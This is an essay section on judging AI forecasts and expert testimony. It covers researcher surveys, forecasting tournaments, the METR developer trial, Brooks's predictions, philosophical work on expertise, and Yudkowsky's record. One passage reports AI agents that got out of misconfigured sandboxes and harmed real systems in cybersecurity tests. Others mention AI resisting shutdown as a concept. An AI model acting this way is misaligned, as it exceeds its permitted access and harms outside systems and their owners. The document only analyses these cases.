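### Asking the researchers

Collections of published predictions depend on who chose to publish one, so Grace and her colleagues also surveyed AI researchers directly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which Robert Wiblin cited against Brooks, reports answers from 352 researchers who had published at the field's two leading conferences. They gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, or by about 2061. Researchers from Asia put it 30 years away, and those from North America 74. Both groups had published at the same conferences, so a difference in technical ability is unlikely to explain the 44-year gap.

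When Grace's group repeated the survey in 2022, 738 researchers gave a date of 2060, almost unchanged after six years. The group surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the date moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two surveys. AI researchers had been able to read about the technology behind it since GPT-3 came out in 2020, but many seem to have changed their minds at the same time as the public.

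The same survey produced a much later date, 2116, for full automation of labour. Grace's group asked some researchers, chosen at random, about machines being able to do every task, and others about machines being able to do every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so a person who expects machines to do every task by 2047 ought to expect them to do every occupation by then too. Researchers also gave later dates when asked how likely something was within a certain number of years than when asked how many years it would take to reach a certain probability. An engineer may know AI very well and still have no settled opinion about dates.

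Some of the narrower milestones in these surveys have now come due.

| What AI would do | Survey | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2016 | 2022 | No robot could by then |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2016 | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did in 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high mark | 2016 | 2026 | Chatbots did by 2023 |
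| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | 2050 | AI did in 2025 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | AI did in 2026 |

The last question gave the Millennium Prize Problems as an example. These are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to one of them, about the Navier-Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians had checked it by the next day. (Armstrong and Sotala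 had used this very problem in 2012 as an example of work that depends on insight, which they thought much harder to put a date on than work that mainly takes effort and money.)

A median date of 2050 allows for an earlier success, so one surprise would be weak evidence of poor forecasting. But the researchers' dates for both mathematical milestones were about 25 years too late, and a robot they expected within six years didn't appear. They seem to have underestimated how fast AI would improve at text, code and mathematics, and overestimated how fast it would learn to handle objects. The researchers knew far more about machine learning than the average voter, but Grace's group didn't put the same questions to a matching group of outsiders, so the surveys can't show whether outsiders would have done even worse.

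### Superforecasters against specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared specialists with superforecasters, people selected for an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting tournaments. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, who are mostly generalists. The other participants specialised in AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or related risks. Participants made forecasts alone and in teams, and spent months trying to change each other's minds.

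In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI specialists and superforecasters mostly failed to persuade each other about AI. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote afterwards that he hadn't seen much evidence that either group knew much about the subject that he didn't already know. He also thought that many superforecasters had dismissed recent progress as more hype without looking closely enough to see why it might be different.

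By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts. Four of these questions were about tests of AI. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

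| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score it reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists did better every time, though they still gave each of these results less than a 50% chance. They gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the specialists by nearly 4 to 1. The four results weren't independent, because all of them depended mainly on how fast language models improved. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65 to 1, would therefore overstate the evidence. A person who was right about the speed of improvement would have done well on all four, so the table is only slightly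 stronger evidence than one correct guess.

The results for climate technology suggest that the AI specialists may have done better simply because people who devote their careers to a technology tend to be optimistic about it. The superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the climate specialists expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. The climate specialists were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. In both fields the specialists expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did, but only AI progressed quickly. The AI specialists may still have known something useful, and four related questions are too little evidence to show which explanation is right.

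Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored at about the tournament's 3rd percentile, so specialist knowledge or forecasting skill evidently helps. However, the individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

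The Olympiad also allows a direct comparison between one builder and one non-builder. In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing on LessWrong about how suddenly AI would improve, and both estimated the probability that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025. Christiano, who had helped invent the standard method for training language models on human feedback and had led a team at OpenAI that trained them, said 8%. Yudkowsky, a theorist who has never had such a job, said at least 16%. The outcome therefore favours Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1, which is weak evidence about him and almost none about non-builders in general. But anyone who ignored Yudkowsky because he doesn't train models would have missed the better forecast.

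### A panel of 339 experts

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a larger project, in which the same people answer new questions every month and earn money for accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

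The differences between the four kinds of expert were small and rarely statistically significant. If building AI made people much better at predicting it, we would expect the industry group's forecasts to differ noticeably from the economists'. Individuals within the groups disagreed a great deal. For example, a quarter of the experts expected less than 10% of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, while another quarter expected more than half. The experts as a whole expected faster progress than the public did, but much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

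Similar forecasts are about equally accurate, whatever the outcome. For example, in August and September 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. All four kinds of expert, the superforecasters and the public gave roughly the same figures. OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem appeared about a year later.

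The panellists' written reasons are more informative than their numbers. Those who gave high probabilities often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. Those who gave low ones tended not to mention this or dismissed what companies say. One panellist with mathematical expertise wrote that current AI didn't seem able to do this kind of creative work "at all". Another quoted the Clay Institute's president, who thought AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Taking a company's claim seriously helped in this case and didn't require any ability to write software, though a habit of believing such claims would have misled people on many other occasions. Some of the low answers had little to do with AI, because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after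 publication before it awards a prize, and several panellists thought this made the early dates almost impossible.

In another question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to predict how the panel would describe AI progress in 2030. Readers pointed out that this isn't the same as asking how likely each kind of progress is, an error they could catch by reading the question carefully. According to a discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it revised its report after a blogger called titotal and others explained the error.

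The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's newer dates for AGI, given in April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a professional in the top tenth at nearly all the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times what a person would cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree that such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that they would, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters 2047. Because the 2050 date depends on that assumption, the experts' forecasts imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), which is less than even odds.

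Superforecasters had been more sceptical than the experts in 2022, but their date was now slightly earlier. Over the previous nine months, they had also revised their answers to a question about how important AI will be by 2040 more than the experts had. People who don't build AI can evidently learn from its progress.

In the same round, panellists predicted how far AI would get by the end of 2026 on a measure published by METR. METR times skilled people on software tasks and works out how long a task can be before an AI system's success rate falls below 80%. When the round opened on 20 April, the best result was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, AI had passed the public's forecast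 and almost reached the experts'. Some of the panel's industry members may have known that stronger models were coming, but too few to move the median much.

### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

Nobody can check most forecasts of AGI for many years, but in 2025 METR ran an easier test of whether experienced programmers could tell how much AI was helping them. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on large, well-established open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, that they expected to take about two hours each. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

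Before they started, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. They had actually taken 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

METR also asked outside specialists to predict the result. Economists expected AI to cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning researchers expected 38%. Both groups were further off than the developers, and knowing how the models worked gave the researchers no clear advantage over the economists.

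The developers were mistaken about a tool they were using on their own projects. They knew that code better than almost anyone and could see exactly what the AI did, but they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without it. Armstrong and Sotala blamed the same lack of feedback for bad predictions, and it can affect people even in their daily work.

It was a small trial of one kind of programming, and the tools have changed a lot since. From August 2025 METR ran a larger version with 57 developers. Returning developers finished tasks about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without it. In February 2026 METR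 announced that it was redesigning the experiment.

The trial tested how well people judge current tools, which is different from forecasting what future ones will do. Someone could misjudge their own speed and still be right about AI in 2030. But builders often support a forecast by describing how AI has changed their own work, and the trial is a good reason to ask whether they measured that change or are relying on an impression.

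### Brooks keeps score

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most give the earliest year in which something will happen, and some give a year by which it will happen. In his latest review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) thinks the list has held up pretty well but was "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers thought it very pessimistic in 2018.

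His best predictions have been about machines that have to work in the physical world. He predicted that driverless taxis wouldn't operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In 2025 Waymo, the leading company, served five major cities. He was also right to doubt that robots would soon carry parcels up to people's front doors or help old people out of bed. He now thinks he was too hopeful, because he had expected laboratories to demonstrate a delivery robot by about 2025. His decades of putting robots into people's homes seem to have taught him something that the AI researchers surveyed about a laundry robot didn't know.

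Brooks's record on software is harder to judge. He predicted that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody would already have published papers about it. He counts large language models as fulfilling this, and the key paper did come out in 2017. But language models are deep learning, so a strict judge might not count the prediction as correct. He admits that in 2018 he had no idea it would be language models. That spring, in an essay on the origins of AI, he wrote that "We are not at any sudden inflection point." He gave no date for that claim, so whether it was wrong is debatable.

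The form of Brooks's predictions also helps him. A prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2028 comes true if nobody ever does it. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, his mid-2026 update, settled seven predictions early, nearly all of them of this kind. Anyone who routinely doubted new technology could build an impressive record the same way. To test his judgement properly, we would need to compare his dates with somebody else's on the same questions, including questions where the technology arrived sooner than people expected.

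Brooks also judges his own predictions. For about two years he has allowed himself some "hemming and hawing" when a technology seems to have arrived but isn't what its makers promised. For example, Waymo's cars can get guidance from remote workers, and the company pays people to shut doors that passengers have left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of its cars blocked junctions while they waited for help. Brooks is right that this isn't the driverless car people were talking about in 2018, but such exceptions are easier to trust when someone else decides where they apply.

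In 2018 he nearly forecast that Bitcoin, then at about $13,000, would fall to $200, but he stopped because he had no experience of cryptocurrency and the price already made no sense to him. He now tells himself to predict only in fields he knows. That is good advice for anyone, but it doesn't settle how far a robot builder's knowledge extends into language models.

Brooks's list can't show that builders predict better than other people, because several of the people he was arguing against were builders too. He wrote many of the space predictions in reply to Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX makes rockets. Musk expected people on Mars much sooner than Brooks did. Brooks was closer to the truth, though he now thinks even his own dates were wildly optimistic.

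### What "expert" means in these studies

These studies sorted people by where they had published, who employed them or what they had predicted before, not by whether they could build AI or any other software. An economist may write code every day, some superforecasters are programmers, and a computer science professor may not have trained a model for ten years. The small differences that Murphy and colleagues found between computer scientists and economists are therefore weak evidence that building makes no difference. The differences could be small even if people who train the most advanced models had a large advantage, as long as the sample included few of those people. Only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the people the institute invited but only 8% of those who took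 part.

The groups also aren't independent. A superforecaster can read AI researchers' published work and survey answers, then adjust for the usual mistakes. If she matches their accuracy, she has shown that a person needn't build AI to predict it, but she may still depend on people who build it.

People also choose their field partly because of what they already believe. Someone who thought in 2005 that AI would go nowhere for fifty years was less likely to start a doctorate in it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guesses that groups selected for optimism in this way give median dates about two decades earlier than other people. Researchers who work on AI's dangers may be selected similarly, since they might have chosen another career if they didn't expect powerful AI soon. On the panel, 28% of the experts who answered had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long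 worried about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving these people less weight, and the results hardly changed. Selection for optimism can't explain everything, since AI researchers were decades too pessimistic about mathematics. But it does mean that specialists may differ from other people for reasons other than what they learned on the job.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says the main weaknesses of expert surveys include selection effects, wording effects and people's tendency to stay close to the first figure they see. It also notes that surveys have consistently moved towards earlier dates for AGI. Researchers who keep revising in one direction were probably too slow to revise before, though a survey can't show whether they have now revised enough.

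The hardest problem is that the important forecasts can't be checked yet. The Forecasting Research Institute hoped that people with good short-term records would share a view about the long term, which others would then have reason to adopt. They didn't in the 2022 tournament, where the most accurate forecasters were as worried about AI causing a catastrophe by 2100 as the least accurate. So even if builders did prove better at predicting next year's models, nobody could yet say whether they would also be better at predicting the next fifty years.

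The tournament's next set of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

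## How a listener should weigh a builder's word against an argument

Most people who need an opinion about AI can't wait until 2030 to see whose forecasts came true, and they can't check every argument themselves. A member of parliament who has to vote on an AI bill might hear from an engineer who trains large models, a philosopher who has studied AI risk for years, and an economist who thinks both are exaggerating. She can follow some of what they say, but for the rest she has to decide whom to believe, and how much it matters that only the engineer has built AI systems.

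### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can sensibly choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party assessments (including degrees and other credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Arguments give a listener limited help because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only an expert can tell whether they are true. The member of parliament can see that "nobody has seen it fail" doesn't imply "it can't fail", but she can't tell whether a training method makes models more honest. She can also watch how the two sides answer each other. If the engineer answers each of the philosopher's objections and the philosopher never answers the engineer's, that is some evidence that the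 engineer knows more. A reader in 1968 who knew nothing about computers could have used this test to prefer Papert to Dreyfus on what programs can do. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of knowledge, since people can practise them. This matters for AI because much of the debate now takes place in interviews and podcasts.

Agreement counts only if the people who agree are partly independent. Suppose one engineer says that a claim is true and a second engineer agrees. The listener should multiply her odds by two fractions:

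(chance the first would say so if it's true ÷ chance if it's false) × (chance the second would then agree if it's true ÷ chance if it's false)

If the second engineer repeats whatever the first says, the second fraction is 1 and his agreement adds no evidence. Goldman points out that the same is true if the second engineer agrees only 80% or 40% of the time, provided he is as likely to agree with a false claim as with a true one. His agreement adds evidence only if he would sometimes have caught the first engineer's mistake. Ten engineers who have all read the same internal test report therefore provide an amount of evidence closer to that of one engineer than of ten, and a philosopher who reached their conclusion in a different way might add more than an eleventh engineer.

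Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement among experts, because established experts give them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. Credentials work well for judging who can build a bridge. But no university has a record of certifying people who later turned out to be right about AGI, and the committee that gave LeCun, Hinton and Bengio the Turing Award was judging their work on neural networks.

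On interests, he cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by non-profits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have chosen more promising drugs to study, but a reader who knew only who had funded the reports would still have had reason to discount the favourable ones.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Most people can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there at the time will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about the subject. On AI, specialists have so far shown a modest advantage on a few related questions about the near future, and nobody yet has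 a track record on AGI.

### Who is trespassing

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, and then told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses him as an example of an expert who passes judgement in a field where he lacks the necessary evidence or skills. Defenders of the building requirement would say a philosopher who writes about software is doing the same.

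A critic who has never built software is sometimes trespassing on engineering, as Dreyfus was when he explained how far ahead a checkers program could search. But Ballantyne is most interested in what he calls hybridized questions, which take evidence or skills from several fields to answer, and nearly every question about AI's effects is hybridized. Whether AI will do most office work by 2040 depends on what models can learn, what they cost to run, and what employers and courts will allow. An engineer who answers confidently is trespassing on economics and law, and also on philosophy if she adds that the system won't really be intelligent.

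Ballantyne considers three excuses a trespasser might offer, and people in the AI debate have used all of them. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, as Agre's colleagues said of philosophy. The second is that evidence from one's own field settles the matter. A valid proof that AGI is impossible would make this a good excuse, but the attempt by van Rooij and colleagues shows how easily such a proof can go wrong. The third is that one's skills carry over, as the LessWrong commenter claimed for programming.

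Psychologists have found that skills carry over best between similar tasks. In one experiment, boys shot at an underwater target with an air gun, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the target's depth changed. In another, experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number, because adding had worked on the other problems. A programmer's training may well help her find a gap in a proof, but it may also lead her to treat a parliament's problems like software bugs.

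Ballantyne advises people to gain expertise in the other field or hold fewer confident opinions about it. Since most important questions require trespassing, or making judgments outside one's own field, he also advises never doing it alone. He allows conditional claims as well. A philosopher can say that if training gives models stable goals, they will have reasons to resist being switched off, and leave whether training does this to people who study trained models. An engineer can do the same with premises about law or economics.

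The economist Noah Smith objects in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* by asking who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. His title suggests the opposite offence of occupying a question without being able to answer it, which is a serious worry with AGI. By Ballantyne's own definition, experts must have enough evidence and skill to answer their field's questions reliably or responsibly, or at least to recognise which ones are still open. It's doubtful that anyone can reliably say when AGI will arrive or what it will do. If nobody can, everyone who is very confident about it is trespassing, whether or not they can program.

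### When an argument makes its author's standing irrelevant

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "argument screens off authority" as a rule for combining arguments with expert opinion. He explained it with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. While it's running, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it's night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who can see the sprinkler running should say 90%, and learning that it's night changes nothing, because night mattered only by making the sprinkler more likely to be on.

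True claims tend to have good arguments for them, and good arguments persuade experts, so an expert's belief is a sign that a good argument exists. A listener who has examined the whole argument no longer needs that sign, so the author's expertise makes no difference.

Yudkowsky added that in practice authority always carries some weight. An expert is more likely to know about counterevidence, and some steps in an argument depend on judgement that takes decades to acquire. People also rarely write down everything that persuaded them. Most listeners can check only part of an argument and have to take the rest on trust.

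An example with invented numbers shows how much an endorsement should count in that case. A listener starts at even odds on the claim that a certain training method will stop producing improvements before AI reaches human level. She reads an argument for the claim, checks what she can, and judges that she would be six times as likely to meet an argument this good if the claim were true as if it were false. Her odds are now 6 to 1, or 86%.

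Then she hears that an experienced engineer endorses the claim. Suppose engineers endorse 70% of true claims of this kind and 40% of false ones. If she had heard only the endorsement, it would have multiplied her odds by 70 ÷ 40 = 1.75, raising her probability from 50% to 64%. But the engineer probably believes the claim partly because of the argument she has just read. Suppose that when the argument is this good, engineers endorse 78% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. The endorsement now multiplies her odds by only 78 ÷ 60 = 1.3.

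| What the listener counts | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The argument alone | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| The argument, then the endorsement at 1.3 | 7.8 to 1 | 89% |
| The argument, then the endorsement at 1.75 | 10.5 to 1 | 91% |

The last row double-counts some of the evidence. The error is small with one engineer but grows quickly as more are added. Counting five endorsements at 1.75 each would bring the listener to 99%, even if all five engineers had only read the same argument and liked it.

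The factor of 1.3 represents what the engineer knows that the listener hasn't been able to check, such as failed experiments she never wrote up. If she publishes them and the listener can follow them, the factor moves towards 1. A listener who can't follow the argument at all can use only the 1.75. Building experience should therefore matter most to listeners who understand the subject least, but they are also the least able to tell whether that experience is relevant.

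### When builders disagree

LeCun's opinion of AI risk has not softened. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction and considers Anthropic's Dario Amodei "deluded", according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In Seoul that October, he called an AI takeover science fiction and opposed slowing development, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

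Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, disagree with him. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists experts' rough guesses of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe: 0% for LeCun, about 50% for Hinton and almost 100% for Yudkowsky. Bengio was worried enough in October 2026 to urge safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. In July of that year, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

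In the invented example, engineers endorse 78% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, so they decline to endorse 22% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones. An endorsement therefore multiplies the listener's odds by 78 ÷ 60 = 1.3, and a refusal multiplies them by 22 ÷ 40 = 0.55. The argument alone gave her odds of 6 to 1, or 86%. If one engineer endorses the claim and another, judging independently, refuses, her odds become 6 × 1.3 × 0.55, or about 4.3 to 1. That is 81%, slightly below where she started. The refusal changes her odds more than the endorsement does because engineers usually endorse claims with arguments this good. She should ask the second engineer for his reasons.

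LeCun's reasons are fairly easy to examine. He said in Seoul that today's AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. But AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, so this is a big exception for anyone worried about AI that improves AI. He also said that AI will advance gradually in many areas, which would rule out a superhuman system suddenly appearing and taking control. If he's right about the pace, people will have more time to notice problems. Whether they use that time depends on companies and governments, and his experience with neural networks gives him no special authority on what those institutions will do.

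According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, he blames recent incidents involving rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running software safely). Anthropic's account of four incidents in its own cybersecurity tests partly supports him, since a misconfiguration had connected its models to the internet. But Anthropic also judged that the models had behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that they were attacking real systems. A leaky sandbox explains how an agent got out, but not why it then did harm.

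The letter's 1,100 signatures show that concern is common inside the companies, but a listener shouldn't treat them as 1,100 separate pieces of evidence. Many of the signatories work in the same few buildings and read the same internal results. If each signature independently multiplied the odds of catastrophe by only 1.01, together they would multiply those odds by about 57,000, which is absurd for a question on which Turing Award winners disagree. The signatories asked for tools to control the pace of development, and a person could want those while thinking catastrophe unlikely.

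The builders' wide disagreement suggests that nobody has yet learned enough from building AI to settle the question. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, don't give answers ranging from 0% to 50% when someone asks whether a reactor design will explode.

### What builders and critics stand to gain

LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to today's language models. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he called Elon Musk's company xAI a "failure" and warned that AI labs faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised prices. It also reports that he was raising $1 billion for his own approach at the time. His investors have reason to hope he is right about language models. But he said much the same in 2024, when he worked at Meta and it was spending heavily on them, so the money can't fully explain his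 opinion.

It's harder to say what the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI gain by warning about AI. A warning that a product may become dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and strict rules might hurt smaller competitors more. But a slowdown could cost both companies much revenue. In the cancer-drug study, unfavourable reports paid for by drug companies were rare and therefore more telling. Warnings from AI companies would deserve similar weight only if they clearly went against the companies' interests.

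Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, is suspicious of AI company employees who warn about the technology. In an interview, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he said that many of the young people at these companies "aren't really engineers" and come from philosophy or the humanities. When they resign, he said, they get attention and feel virtuous, and they already have their stock options.

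Jordan is applying the building requirement to people inside the AI companies. His standard, experience of developing real products for real people at a large company, would also exclude many academics. The stock options he mentions are also a reason to keep quiet, because someone who still owns shares in an AI company loses money if public alarm reduces their value. He may be right that some employees enjoy the attention, but a listener would need to know that about a particular person to use it as evidence.

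Professional critics have interests too. Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), depends on donors who share his fears, and he and Soares have a book to sell. A sceptic who has spent ten years saying that AI is overrated would find it embarrassing to change position. Critics usually have less money at stake than an AI executive, but a reputation built on one opinion can be just as hard to give up.

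A speaker's interests affect how much a listener should trust the speaker's word, but they matter much less when the speaker gives an argument she can check. If Jordan had shown that a particular warning rested on a mistake about how training works, it wouldn't matter who held stock options.

### How much AI experts know about AI safety

A listener who trusts builders about AI's dangers assumes they have studied the subject. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by surveying 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning. About two thirds were academics. He asked how well they knew several terms from AI safety and ordinary machine learning.

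| Term | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem (getting AI to do what people intend) | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence (very different goals giving AI reasons to seek the same means) | 63% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |

Field reports in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. If the table is right, that figure is wrong, because 37% knew at least a little about it.

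The people who knew least about these ideas also worried least. Field suggests that better explanations might change minds. This could be true, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its risks, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. Still, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The table also gives a reason not to overstate this. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training examples. Nearly everyone who trains models does some version of this, yet 43% of these experts barely recognised the name. So an expert could easily understand why a robot might resist being switched off without having met the term "instrumental convergence".

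Field emailed 1,090 people and only about 10% answered, so the sample may be unusual. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship he belonged to. Safety researchers disagreed much more strongly than the others with the statement that people can always turn off AI that misbehaves, averaging 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.71 for people in industry. But every average he gives for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh (1.29 is 9 ÷ 7), which suggests only seven of them answered.

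Even so, the survey weakens the assumption that building AI makes a person well informed about arguments for its dangers. In Ballantyne's terms, some engineers are trespassing when they dismiss those arguments. The safety researchers, by contrast, knew somewhat less about the harder machine-learning concepts.

### Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky is the hardest case for both sides. He did not attend high school or college, has never trained a leading AI model, and probably did more than anyone except Nick Bostrom to make people take the danger of superhuman AI seriously. Someone who strictly required building experience in 2005 would have ignored him. Hinton and Bengio later came to share his general concern, though not his near-certainty of disaster.

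Yudkowsky did once try to build AGI. In 2001 his institute was designing a programming language for this, called Flare, and Flare's documentation said it would solve problems that "cannot realistically be solved in any other language". By 2003 he expected to use Java instead. In a recruitment page from that year, he named programming ability as the main qualification and was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful". So at the time he also thought that people working on AGI had to be able to program. In *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), the programmer Jeff Kaufman recounts that a machine-learning researcher later showed him the page as the work of a crank. Yudkowsky told Kaufman that he regarded the page more like an old scientific paper that the field has moved past than like something to retract.

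*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) argues that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky about AI risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. The argument rests mainly on Yudkowsky's record. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity. Around 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed people, probably by 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement making a breakthrough with little computing power. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and accumulated content, and AI has since developed more as he expected.

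Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked the examples because they looked bad, that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the earliest prediction, and that he hadn't properly read some of the technical work he criticised. He also took the risk seriously and recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments. He later wrote that he would add caveats to one of his examples or drop it. A fair test would include Yudkowsky's successes, such as giving AI a better chance than Paul Christiano did of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025.

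The worst predictions on the list come from the years when Yudkowsky was trying to build AGI. A defender of the building requirement could say that he never built anything that worked, so he never got the feedback that makes building useful. That's a good reply, but it means that only people who have succeeded meet the requirement, and nobody had succeeded in building AGI.

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, thought Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. Many cautious researchers in a new field have no bold mistakes on record because they never made bold claims. Ngo argued that listeners need original thinkers mainly to learn which ideas to take seriously, and can correct for overconfidence afterwards. For example, a project might be worthwhile only if Yudkowsky's view of AI is right, which he thinks is 90% likely and everyone else thinks is 10% likely. A listener could halve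 his figure to 45% to correct for overconfidence, then give it 30% of the weight and the others' figure 70%. The result would be 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 20%, which is only double everyone else's estimate.

Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied that exact probabilities matter a great deal to people who have to act. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of disaster at 99.99%. At that probability, work to prevent extinction from engineered diseases would be almost worthless, because it would matter in only one future out of 10,000. A 50% chance of disaster would only halve the value of that work.

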